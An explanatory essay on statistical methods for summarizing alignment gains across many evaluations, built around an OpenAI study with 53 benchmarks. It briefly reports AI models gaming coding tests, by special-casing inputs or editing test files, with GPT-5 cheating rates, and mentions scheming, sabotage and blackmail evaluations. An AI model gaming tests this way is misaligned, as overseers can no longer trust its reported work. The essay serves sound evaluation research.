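# Summarizing Alignment Gains Across Many Different Evaluations: Statistical Pitfalls and Sound Reporting

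## What a claim of broad alignment improvement asserts

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people would want, which means honestly, within the limits their users and developers set, and without doing harm. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A developer first trains such a model to predict text, then adjusts its behavior with further training. One common method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates responses and training makes those with higher reward scores more likely.

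Researchers who propose a new way of training for good behavior mostly use evaluations to show that it works. They may run dozens of evaluations on a model that received the new training and on one that did not, then report how many scores rose and by how much on average. They may then claim that the training made the model broadly better aligned. Whether the results support that claim depends on exactly what it covers and which kinds of luck the researchers have ruled out.

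### Two evaluations, and why researchers run dozens

An evaluation is a set of test items with a scoring rule that yields one score for a model. An item is a single prompt, question or scenario. The grader, which scores each response, is a fixed rule, a person or another language model. A published evaluation is called a benchmark.

Some alignment evaluations set a trap. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took existing coding tasks and altered the tests that check the code, so that the tests contradict the instructions. One of their illustrations asks for a function that reports whether a number is prime, while the altered test demands that the function deny that 7 is prime. A correct program fails this test. To pass, the model has to cheat, say by adding a line that returns "false" for the number 7, or by editing the test file. The prompt forbids both and tells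 the model to stop and point out the faulty test. The grader needs no judgment here. It runs the tests, and the share of tasks passed is the cheating rate. (Zero is ideal, so a study in which higher scores mean better behavior has to turn the scale around.)

Even a rule this clear depends on valid test items. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies what happens when training rewards misbehavior, used the same benchmark. It dropped 54 of 348 tasks in one part of the study and 66 of 348 in another because the alteration had broken the test file.

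HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company built it with 262 physicians and grades responses on 48,562 criteria. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion carries positive or negative points, and the grader marks it as met or not met. One criterion might award points for telling a patient with chest pain to seek emergency care, and another might subtract points for an invented drug dose. The grader has to read the response and judge it, and a mediocre answer can earn some of the points, whereas the coding task has only pass and fail.

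A model could do well on one of these and badly on the other, which is the simplest reason to run more than one. But scores can differ even between evaluations of the same failing. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, cheated on 76% of the altered tasks drawn from real software projects and on 2.9% of the similarly altered tasks drawn from programming puzzles. On the same puzzles with a different kind of alteration, in which two tests contradict each other, changing the prompt cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Running only one of these versions would have given a misleading picture of how often the model cheats. Running many evaluations, with different tasks, prompts and graders, is the natural way to guard against this.

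### A study with 53 evaluations

In June 2026, a team at OpenAI published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which reports more about its many evaluations than most studies do. The team tested whether rewarding good conduct in realistic conversations would improve a model's behavior on tests unlike those conversations. They listed fifteen "beneficial traits", including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (openness to correction and shutdown), and had a language model write conversations that challenged each trait in one of twelve domains, such as health, law or engineering.

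Every conversation came with criteria for a good response. Jagadeesh and colleagues give an example in which a user writing a blog post about a turmeric compound for Crohn's disease cannot find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. The criteria are a clear retraction, no invented citations, and only claims that the user can check.

The main experiment compares a model trained with reinforcement learning on 5% trait conversations and 95% standard data with a baseline trained on 100% standard data. Both started from the same point and used the same amount of computation. Matching the computation matters because more reinforcement learning of any kind might raise some scores, and if the baseline were an earlier, less trained model, that rise would be wrongly attributed to the traits. On fresh conversations of the kind used in training, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607,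 which is roughly what one would expect from training on them.

The more interesting results come from 53 other evaluations, which the team describes as independently constructed. Some are public and some internal to OpenAI, and they cover deception, scheming, cheating on code, safety, health and mental health. The gain on an evaluation is the treated model's score minus the baseline's, with scores oriented so that higher is better. Jagadeesh and colleagues found a positive gain on 44 of the evaluations and a mean gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After a correction for testing many evaluations at once, 30 improvements and 3 regressions were statistically significant. The differences on the other 20, including 14 gains, could plausibly be noise. The team also trained several other models as checks, including one whose trait conversations were all about health, one whose trait conversations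 excluded health and science, and one rewarded for generic helpfulness.

### Three claims of rising strength

Numbers like these can serve as evidence for at least three claims, which need different amounts of it.

The weakest claim, the *model claim*, is that this trained model beats this baseline model on these evaluations. Both models are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from measurement. Part of it comes from the choice of items, since another 200 questions on the same subject might have suited the baseline better. The rest comes from sampling responses, because a language model picks its words partly at random and the same prompt can get an honest reply on one attempt and a dishonest one on the next. More items and more responses per item reduce both kinds of uncertainty.

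The *method claim* is that the training procedure yields a better model whenever someone applies it. Each training run executes the procedure once and produces one model. The training seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples, differs from run to run, so the resulting models differ too. Suppose two baseline runs that differ only in their seed typically end up four points apart on some evaluation. A four-point gain for one treated model over one baseline model would then be weak evidence for the method, even if the evaluation contained thousands of items, and testing the claim would require more training runs.

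The strongest claim is the *general claim* that the method improves aligned behavior as such, including on evaluations nobody has run. For this claim, the 53 evaluations in the OpenAI study are a sample of all the reasonable ways to test a model's conduct, and a different 53 could have given a different result. The evidence for the general claim depends on how many evaluations there are, how much they differ from one another, and how they were chosen. The general claim also has the same uncertainty as the method claim, because both are about a procedure rather than one model.

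This distinction predates language models. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, separated three questions: which of two trained classifiers is more accurate, which learning algorithm produces more accurate classifiers, and which algorithm will do better in new domains. He called the last "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning". He also stressed that a test for the second question must run each algorithm several times to account for randomness in training. A test based on a single trained pair is appropriate only for someone who already believes that training varies little.

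The OpenAI authors' wording varies among the three claims. They make the model claim when they write that the training "improves performance on over 80% of these out-of-distribution benchmarks", meaning benchmarks that differ from the training data, for instance in domain, task format or grader. In the accompanying blog post, Jagadeesh and colleagues make a cautious form of the method claim when they write that such training "can produce broad improvements across dozens of benchmarks measuring aligned and beneficial behavior". One good run is enough to show that a method *can* work, provided that the gain came from the method and not from luck. The paper's abstract ends with a suggestion closer to the general claim, that the approach "can produce models that are more robustly aligned with human flourishing".

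They also call their set of evaluations "large and broad but necessarily incomplete" and their results "evidence for a promising research direction rather than a complete solution", and they ask for tests on more diverse model families. In the blog post, they call the work an "early proof of concept". They acknowledge that some of the 53 evaluations may draw on the same underlying tendencies as the trained traits, but they see this as part of their hypothesis, not only a weakness.

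The paper's statistics mostly concern the model claim. The main comparison is between one treated model and one baseline, and the error bars in the figures are standard errors over samples.

### Error bars on one evaluation

For years, people usually compared language models by printing the highest score in bold. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) argues that an evaluation is an experiment and that researchers should analyze it with the statistics other sciences use for theirs. Miller treats the evaluation's items as if they were drawn at random from a large, unseen population of similar items, so a model's score on those items is an estimate of its score on the whole population.

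In a hypothetical evaluation with 200 pass-or-fail items, each model attempts each item once. The baseline passes 120 items, a score of 60%. The treated model passes 138, or 69%, so the gain is 9 percentage points.

The *standard error* of a score is the typical size of the error from drawing these particular items and responses rather than others. For pass-or-fail items it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of items. The baseline's standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), about 3.5 points, and the treated model's is about 3.3. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the gain would be √(3.5² + 3.3²), or about 4.8 points.

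A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For this gain, it runs from about −0.3 to +18.3 points. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gain.

The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true gain were zero. Here the observed gain is 1.9 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.06. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less, so this result is not quite significant.

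A p-value of 0.06 does not mean that there is a 6% chance that the training did nothing. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) puts this mistake first in a list of 25. It also explains that the calculation assumes both a true gain of zero and everything else in the statistical model, including how the data arose. A tiny p-value indicates that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which one. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found confusion about these matters even among people with advanced statistical training.

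The calculation so far threw away something useful, namely that both models attempted the same 200 items. Suppose the results line up like this:

| | Baseline passes | Baseline fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Treated model passes** | 108 | 30 |
| **Treated model fails** | 12 | 50 |

The models agree on 158 items, so the whole gain comes from the other 42, which split 30 to 12. A *paired comparison* takes the difference on each item (+1, 0 or −1) and computes the standard error from those differences, which gives 3.2 points instead of 4.8. The gain is still 9 points, but the confidence interval now runs from about 2.8 to 15.2 and the p-value falls to about 0.005, so the same responses that were inconclusive before are now fairly strong evidence.

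Pairing works because the same items tend to be hard for different models. A sample with unusually many difficult items lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of this shared error. The variance of the gain (the square of its standard error) is the sum of the two scores' variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Miller calls the reduction "free" because it requires no new data. A reader who judges a gain by whether two separate error bars overlap will therefore often be too pessimistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, for typical pairs of models on a benchmark of 164 coding problems, pairing lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and averaging over repeated responses brings it down to between 2 and 4.

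The right width for an interval depends on the quantity being estimated. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the population is wider because it also accounts for the choice of questions. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the fixed questions but not over the population.

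The simple formula can also fail because it treats items as independent, which they are not when several questions concern the same passage of text. On one reading benchmark, Miller found that the proper standard error was about three times the naive one. The formula is also unreliable for small evaluations. In simulations with 100 items, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The interval also shrinks toward zero width near a perfect score. In the OpenAI study's evaluation of unhealthy emotional reliance, the treated model scored 1.000 and the baseline 0.825. The usual formula gives the perfect score a standard error of zero, which implies that the model would never fail another item. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives, such as the Wilson interval, that remain reasonable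 for scores near 0 or 1.

A single evaluation of this size can easily miss a real improvement. Miller calculates that a paired comparison with 198 items and one response per item needs a true difference of 13.2 points to reach significance 80% of the time. Collecting ten responses per item lowers that to 7.5 points. The models in Miller's example disagree on individual items about twice as often as the pair in the table above, so their comparison is noisier. Under Miller's conditions, with one response per item, a true gain of 9.1 points, the average in the OpenAI study, would fail to reach significance on a single evaluation more than half the time. A researcher with 53 such evaluations therefore has good reason to analyze them together.

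## Counting the evaluations that improved

The simplest summary of many evaluations is the *win count*, the number with a positive gain. For the main comparison in the OpenAI study, it is 44 of 53, or 83%. The count uses only the direction of each result. The *sign test* gives the probability that chance alone would produce a count this high.

### The sign test

Suppose the new training made no difference on any evaluation. Noise would still push the two scores apart a little, and each gain would be as likely to be negative as positive, like a coin toss. The probability of exactly k wins in n evaluations is then C(n, k)/2ⁿ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k evaluations out of n. Summing this from k = 44 to k = 53 gives the probability of at least 44 wins in 53 evaluations, which is about 6 in 10 million. The average would be 26.5 wins, with a standard deviation of 3.6, so 44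 wins is almost five standard deviations above average, and even 35 would have been statistically significant.

That tiny probability rests on assumptions, any of which could fail:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Section that examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Each evaluation is a separate toss | Evaluations of similar behavior rise and fall together | Correlated evaluations and how many independent tests they amount to |
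| No single piece of luck affects many tosses | One lucky training run lifts many scores at once | Variation between training runs |
| Nobody picked the evaluations to suit the method | The team builds or keeps evaluations on which its method does well | Evaluations built or chosen by the team that trained the model |

Treating the evaluation results as independent is easier to defend for a claim about the two models than for a claim about the training method. With both models fixed, the noise arises separately in each evaluation, so the results are nearly independent unless evaluations share items. A claim about the method must also account for random variation in the training run, which affects all 53 evaluations.

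Even if all its assumptions hold, the test can only provide evidence against the hypothesis that nothing changed. It cannot show why the scores rose. They might have risen just because the treated model refuses more requests, a possibility covered in the section on refusal, capability and test awareness.

### What a win can hide

A win can be only noise. When Jagadeesh and colleagues tested the model whose trait conversations were all about health, it scored 0.877 on a general misalignment evaluation, against 0.840 for the baseline. That 3.7-point gain has a p-value of 0.27 and a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +10 points, so the true change could well be a small decline. On impossible coding tasks, the same model scored 0.400 against 0.136, a gain of 26.4 points that stayed significant after correction for multiple tests. Each result counts equally as one of the model's 17 wins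 out of 19.

The count also ignores the size of the gains. In the main comparison, 16 of the 53 evaluations use data from real user traffic. The treated model did better on 14 of these (88%) and on 30 of the other 37 (81%). Yet its mean gain on the real-traffic evaluations was 3.6 points, less than a third of the roughly 11.5 points it gained on the others.

Splitting the 53 results by direction and significance recovers some of the lost information:

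| | Improved | Did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| **Statistically significant** | 30 | 3 |
| **Not significant** | 14 | 6 |

The 30 significant improvements are the best-supported part of the result. The treated model really scores higher than the baseline on nearly all of those evaluations, although a few of the improvements could be false positives because there were so many tests.

The 14 other improvements are harder to interpret. Some are probably true gains that the evaluations were too small to confirm, and some are probably noise. A rough check is to look at all 20 inconclusive results together. If they were pure noise, about 10 would be positive, and the chance of 14 or more would be about 6%. The results lean toward improvement, but not by enough to rule out pure noise.

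The 3 significant regressions passed the same statistical test as the 30 improvements, but a win count leaves them out. In alignment, a regression may matter more than an improvement. If a model flattered its users less but helped more often with dangerous requests, it would have one win and one loss, but few developers would consider them equally important. Readers need to know which evaluations got worse and by how much. The remaining 6 results are ties or small declines, which are as inconclusive as the 14 small gains.

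### What counts as one evaluation

Researchers can change a win count without running anything new, because they decide what counts as one evaluation. Suppose six of the ten evaluations in a suite improved, and one of the six is an honesty evaluation whose five subscores all rose. The researchers could list these subscores separately. They could also add four slightly reworded copies of another evaluation that improved.

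| How the researchers count | Wins | Probability of at least this many by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Ten evaluations | 6 of 10 (60%) | 0.38 |
| Honesty evaluation split into five | 10 of 14 (71%) | 0.09 |
| Four near-copies added as well | 14 of 18 (78%) | 0.015 |
| Instead, one evaluation that got worse split into five | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0.79 |

The third row looks like solid evidence, but the researchers have learned almost nothing that they did not know in the first.

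This can easily happen without intent to mislead, because the right grouping is often unclear. The OpenAI team's list of public evaluations includes one family that covers alignment questions, blackmail, goals, sabotage and strict misalignment. One could defend counting that family once or five times. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, examined the same choice in Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, a large evaluation suite. The version they studied combined 40 datasets into 16 groups, partly to keep any one skill from dominating. But datasets in the same group did not rank models more similarly than datasets from different groups, and treating all 40 separately made the order of the top models more stable. Splitting can therefore be justified, but it does harm when the parts mostly repeat one another.

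The OpenAI study has a real case of subscores in a win count, though not in its count of 53. To check whether refusals explained the gains, the team compared the two models only on items that neither had refused. They reported gains on 19 of 20 evaluations, with a mean of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven of the 20 are subscores of the team's own trait evaluation, which uses conversations like those in the training data. Without them the count is 12 of 13 and the mean gain is 0.061. The share of wins barely moves, because nearly everything rose, but the average gain almost halves. (One of the 12 wins is a rise from 0.549 to 0.551 on an evaluation of scheming.)

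### What statisticians concluded about vote counting

Medical researchers often have to combine the results of many trials of one treatment. One method is to count the trials for and against the treatment, which statisticians call *vote counting*. Hedges and Olkin wrote an article about vote counting in 1980, and the Cochrane Handbook, a manual for people who review clinical trials, now has firm rules about it.

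In the Handbook chapter *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) accept counting how many effects point in each direction as a fallback when reviewers cannot combine the effects. Such a count can show whether there is any evidence of an effect, but not how large the effect is, and it gives small and large studies equal weight. They call counting only the significant results "unacceptable", because a study too small to detect a real benefit then counts as having found none.

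McKenzie and Brennan cite a proof by Hedges and Vevea that the power of a count of significant results, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect, tends toward zero as studies accumulate, unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate. Suppose a training method improves performance on every evaluation, but each evaluation has only a 40% chance of showing a significant gain. A researcher who requires significant gains on more than half of the evaluations will detect the improvement 17% of the time with 10 evaluations, 6% of the time with 50 and about 0.2% of the time with 200.

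The OpenAI team could establish improvements on 30 of the 53 evaluations, but replacing 44 of 53 with 30 of 53 would be a mistake if it implied that the training helped on only 30. As Miller's example showed, a single evaluation can easily miss a real improvement. With larger evaluations, the team might have established more than 30 improvements, and also more than 3 significant regressions.

Machine learning researchers have long used both kinds of count. Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006) surveyed papers from five years of a leading conference. Depending on the year, between 4% and 16% of the relevant papers counted significant wins, and up to 9% counted all wins.

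The Handbook also requires that each study get only one vote. Its worked example uses invented data from 15 trials of midwife-led maternity care, which report 32 measures of satisfaction, including 11 in a single trial. The reviewers pick one measure per trial. The direction of the effect is known for 12 trials, and 10 of these favor midwife-led care, which gives a p-value of 0.039. The 53 evaluations in the OpenAI study resemble 53 measures from a single trial, since they all compare the same two models. Under a strict reading of the rule, the whole comparison would get one vote on the claim about the method.

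Researchers disagree somewhat about how much even a proper count of directions can support. McKenzie and Brennan suggest using it to estimate the share of effects that favor the treatment, with a confidence interval. For 44 of 53 effects, one of the intervals they recommend would run from about 71% to 91%. Nikolakopoulos (2021), in *Misuse of the sign test in narrative synthesis of evidence*, objects that all studies have the same chance of a positive result only if the treatment does nothing. Otherwise, each study's chance depends on its true effect and its size.

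In one of the paper's deliberately extreme examples, 10 of 12 studies have a slight true benefit and a 55% chance of showing it, while the other 2 have a true harm that they nearly always show. The sign test is then five times as likely to find harm as benefit, and the 95% interval contains the true share of beneficial studies only about 12% of the time. Nikolakopoulos's objection doesn't weaken the calculation for 44 of 53 as evidence against no change at all, but it means that 83% is not a reliable estimate of the share of evaluations that truly improved.

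### Taking the size of the gains into account

A researcher who knows the size of each gain, not just its sign, can use a stronger test. Demšar recommends the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* for comparing two methods over many datasets. The test ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the wins and the losses separately. If the two methods were equally good, the two sums should be similar.

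Demšar's example compares two versions of a program that builds decision trees, one with a tuned setting. Over 14 datasets, the tuned version wins 10 times, loses twice and ties twice. The seven largest differences are all wins. In the Wilcoxon test, with the ties split evenly, the ranks add up to 93 for the tuned version and 12 for the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. A sign test that splits the ties the same way counts 11 wins out of 14, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. The Wilcoxon test gives stronger evidence here because it ranks the differences by size, and both losses were small.

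The signed-rank test also limits the influence of extreme results, since the largest gain gets the top rank whether it is 20 points or 60. But it ranks a 10-point gain on one evaluation above a 5-point gain on another, which is doubtful if the two use different scales. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, adds that the test is miscalibrated when the differences are not symmetrically distributed, and that researchers do not usually check for symmetry. An alignment suite could plausibly show many small gains and a few very large ones, which would not be symmetric. The sign test needs neither a common scale nor symmetry. Both tests assume that the evaluations are independent.

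### Mean win rate on leaderboards

Leaderboards with many models often use *mean win rate*, a measure related to the win count. A model's mean win rate is the share of the other models it beats on each dataset, averaged over the datasets. HELM ranked models this way in the version that Perlitz and colleagues studied, and they judged the method unreliable because a model's rank depends on which other models are on the list.

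In Perlitz and colleagues' simplest example, one model scores 10, 10 and 10 on three datasets and another scores 12, 12 and 8, so the second model wins two of the three. Adding a weak model that scores 9, 9 and 9 ties the two stronger models at four wins each, because the first beats it every time and the second loses to it once. Something similar happened in HELM, where the top two models traded places depending on whether the list included a smaller model from one of their developers. Perlitz and colleagues expect such cases to be common, since developers usually release a model in several sizes.

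A win count for one treated model against one baseline avoids this problem because it involves no third model. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) notes that the Wilcoxon test has the same advantage.

### Why researchers still count wins

Despite its faults, a win count can combine results that have no common scale. There is no natural way to convert a cheating rate on coding tasks into a score on physicians' criteria, but we can tell whether the model improved on each. A win count also can't be dominated by one extreme result. If scores fall by 1 point on nine evaluations and rise by 40 on the tenth, the average gain is 3.1 points, but the win count is 1 of 10. Demšar argues that researchers generally want a method that works well on as many problems as possible, and a count comes closer to measuring that than an average does.

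Some evidence also suggests that counts are harder to manipulate. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many datasets a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top of a leaderboard. On a suite of 24 tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate and 13 under average scores. On a benchmark with 57 subjects, the medians were 44.5 and 16 subjects, respectively.

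Plain win counts do not have all of this protection. Gordienko and colleagues also tried a rule that ranks one model above another if it wins on more tasks, which is how a win count compares two models. Under that rule, 12 of the 24 tasks were enough, one fewer than under average scores.

Counts and averages can also rank systems differently. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes a reanalysis of 296 comparisons of language-processing systems. Averages and methods based on paired comparisons led to different conclusions about the best system roughly 30% of the time.

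## Averaging point gains across different scales

The other headline figure in the OpenAI study is a mean gain of 9.1 percentage points, which Jagadeesh and colleagues calculated by giving all 53 evaluations equal weight. Unlike a win count, the mean reflects the size of each gain. But it treats a point on one evaluation as equal to a point on any other, even though the evaluations measure very different things.

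### What a point measures

On the impossible coding tasks, a one-point gain means the model cheats on one fewer task in every hundred. On HealthBench, it means the model earns roughly another 1% of the available credit, perhaps by adding a useful warning to some of its answers. Averaging the two treats these gains as equal progress.

The scoring rule can affect a score as much as the subject being tested. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, compares two ways of scoring the same multiple-choice questions. One extracts the answer from the model's written response, and the other checks which option the model assigns the highest probability. On one benchmark, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on its written answers and 86.6% on its probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%, so which model ranks higher depends on the scoring rule.

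Papers seldom explain how to convert one scale into another. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collects 157 headline improvements on benchmarks that use a language model as the grader. Only 60 were on scales that could be converted to a common 0-to-5 scale. Another 53 were win rates, and the other 44 could not be converted, in some cases because the paper never stated the range of its scores. Conversion also changes the apparent size of a gain, so 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10 becomes only 0.11 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

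### One comparison on three scales

Even if all scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible result, the choice of scale matters. Two statistically significant gains from the OpenAI team's health-only model show this.

| | Alignment questions | Impossible coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline score** | 0.940 | 0.136 |
| **Treated model's score** | 0.983 | 0.400 |
| **Gain in points** | 4.3 | 26.4 |
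| **Headroom closed** | 72% | 31% |
| **Odds ratio** | 3.7 | 4.2 |

In points, the gain on coding is about six times as large as the gain on alignment questions.

*Headroom closed* is the gain divided by the distance from the baseline score to a perfect score, or (treated − baseline)/(1 − baseline). On the alignment questions, the baseline was 6 points below a perfect score and the treated model gained 4.3 points, closing 72% of the headroom. On coding, the baseline was 86.4 points below a perfect score and the treated model gained 26.4, closing 31%. By this measure, the alignment gain is more than twice the coding gain.

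The *odds ratio* divides the treated model's odds by the baseline's. For a score of p, the odds are p/(1 − p), or successes per failure. If the scores are pass rates, the baseline passed 15.7 alignment questions for each one it failed, and the treated model passed 57.8, a ratio of 3.7. On coding, the odds rose from 0.16 to 0.67, a ratio of 4.2, so the two gains are about the same size by this measure.

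All three calculations are correct, but they differ in which improvements they treat as equal. With points, every avoided failure counts the same. This suits someone who wants to know how many fewer bad responses to expect per hundred, provided the test items resemble the model's actual work.

Headroom closed is the same for a given fractional cut in failures at any starting level, so going from 2% failures to 1% counts as much as going from 80% to 40%. This may be sensible if the last few failures are the hardest to remove, but it makes the measure very sensitive to a few failures near the top of the scale. If there were 300 alignment questions, the baseline would have failed 18 and the treated model 5. If the treated model failed three more, the gain would drop from 4.3 points to 3.3, but headroom closed would drop from 72% to 56%.

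The case for odds comes from *item response theory*, a branch of statistics developed for human exams. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the probability that a model passes an item is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The logarithm of the odds is then a(θ − b), so a given rise in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every item with the same discrimination, whatever its difficulty.

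Multiplying the odds by 4, for instance, would raise a score of 94.0% to 98.4% and a score of 13.6% to 38.6%. The actual results on the two evaluations were close to this, so the health-only training may have caused one underlying shift that looks small on an easy test and large on a hard one. But this interpretation holds only if both evaluations measure the same ability with equally discriminating items. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted their model to eight safety benchmarks, item discrimination varied about tenfold within each one.

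Medical statisticians have argued over similar choices for decades. Training material from Cochrane, the organization behind the Handbook, notes that differences in points can vary more with the baseline risk than ratios do, and that some ratios depend heavily on which outcome one counts. The OpenAI results show the second problem. The coding score nearly tripled while the alignment score rose by 5%, but the alignment questions improved more when measured by the percentage reduction in failures, which is the same as headroom closed. *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes of the risk difference, relative risk* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022) notes that critics have also challenged the arguments that ratios are more consistent, partly because the usual statistical tests are expected to find inconsistency more often in differences than in odds ratios.

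### When a change of scale reverses the result

A single gain has the same sign on all three scales, so a win count does not depend on the scale, but the sign of an average gain can change with it. Suppose a model improves from 0.40 to 0.50 on one evaluation and declines from 0.95 to 0.90 on another. Its mean gain is +2.5 points. Measured as headroom closed, it gains 17% on the first and loses 100% on the second, because its failures double from 5% to 10%, so the mean is about −42%. The mean change in log odds is also negative.

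Comparisons between gains are just as sensitive to the choice of scale. Psychologists face this problem in memory experiments when they ask whether recall improved more in one condition than in another. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* explains that transforming the scores can create or remove such a difference, as long as the two conditions do not move in opposite directions. The same problem affects a claim that training helped more with coding than with honesty if the claim is based only on point gains.

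Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025) compare 16 image models on 19 tasks in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. By average accuracy, the top model led the runner-up by 68.0 to 67.6. They then rescaled each task so that the lowest score became 0 and the highest became 1, using the extremes from many resampled versions of the data. On that scale the runner-up led by 89.5 to 88.4. The difference was inconclusive on both scales, so neither ranking deserved much trust.

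### What the mean of 9.1 points combines

The 16 evaluations built from real user traffic gained far less on average than the other 37, whose mean of about 11.5 points follows from the published figures:

- All 53 evaluations: 53 × 9.1 = 482.3 points in total
- The 16 from user traffic: 16 × 3.6 = 57.6 points
- The other 37: 482.3 − 57.6 = 424.7 points, or about 11.5 each

Rounding in the published means could change the last figure by only about 0.1.

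The 9.1-point mean describes neither group well, and it depends on how many evaluations of each kind the team had. If the two groups had equal weight, the mean would be about 7.5 points. If 37 evaluations had come from user traffic and 16 from elsewhere, it would be about 6 points.

The training may help less in real use than on artificial tests, but the two groups of evaluations probably differ in more than realism. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that many safety evaluations put a model in situations that are very unlikely to occur in real traffic. Models mostly behave well in ordinary conversations, so the baseline may have had fewer points left to gain on the user-traffic evaluations. A gain of 3.6 points there would close 72% of the gap to a perfect score if the baseline averaged 0.95, but only 9% if it averaged 0.60.

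The prompts differ in other ways too. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out that handwritten, synthetic or adversarial prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognizable as tests. To isolate the effect of realism, researchers would need pairs of evaluations with the same subject, grader and difficulty, one with real prompts and one with artificial ones.

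### Medians and trimmed means

One common remedy is to replace the mean with a summary that a few extreme results cannot dominate. The *median* is the middle gain when the gains are sorted. A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the gains at each end and averages the rest. An *interquartile mean* is a trimmed mean that drops a quarter of the gains at each end.

The OpenAI team's refusal check, without its seven trait subscores, provides 13 gains for trying these out. The results depend a good deal on the summary:

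| Summary of the 13 gains | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean gain | 6.1 points |
| Median gain | 5.4 points |
| Interquartile mean | 5.0 points |
| Mean headroom closed | 16% |
| Mean headroom closed, without emotional reliance | 9% |
| Total gain divided by total headroom | 12% |
| Geometric mean of headroom closed | 0 |

The first three figures are fairly close. The mean is highest because of the impossible coding tasks, which gained 21.8 points.

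For the health-only comparison, Jagadeesh and colleagues report a median gain of 12.6 points and a mean of 11.3. At least half of the 19 evaluations therefore gained 12.6 points or more, so a few huge gains cannot account for the high mean. For the 53 evaluations in the main comparison, they report only the mean.

The median uses little of the data, so it is noisy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) compares ways of summarizing game-playing programs' scores over many games and recommends the interquartile mean as a compromise. The interquartile mean is more affected by extreme scores than the median, but it has much narrower confidence intervals and can detect a given improvement with far fewer training runs.

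Medians and trimmed means don't put evaluations on a common scale, but they limit the distortion that one unusual scale can cause. In alignment, their resistance to extremes can also hide large declines. If a model improved by 5 points on 40 evaluations and fell by 50 points on the other 13, its median gain would still be 5 points. The interquartile mean would also be 5 points, because all 13 declines would fall in the lowest quarter, which it excludes. The ordinary mean would be about −8.5 points. A report that uses a median or trimmed mean therefore also needs to list the worst results.

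### Standardized differences and precision weights

Education researchers and psychologists often divide a difference by the standard deviation of the scores. The result is *Cohen's d*:

d = (treated mean − baseline mean)/s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of both sets of scores. If the items are pass-or-fail, the health-only model's gain is about 0.22 standard deviations on alignment questions and 0.62 on impossible coding tasks. The coding gain is still larger, but by a factor of less than three rather than six.

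This calculation removes the original units, but it makes the result depend on how varied the items are. A 5-point gain has a larger d on items that all receive similar partial credit than on a mixed set. The measure also assumes roughly bell-shaped scores with equal spread in both groups. Real test scores often violate these assumptions because many of them cluster at the bottom or top of the scale, as Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) note in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*.

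Another option is to give each gain a weight. According to Cochrane's chapter on meta-analysis, most methods for combining medical studies are variations on a weighted average. The standard version, *inverse-variance weighting*, gives more weight to more precise results:

weighted mean = Σ(gain/SE²)/Σ(1/SE²)

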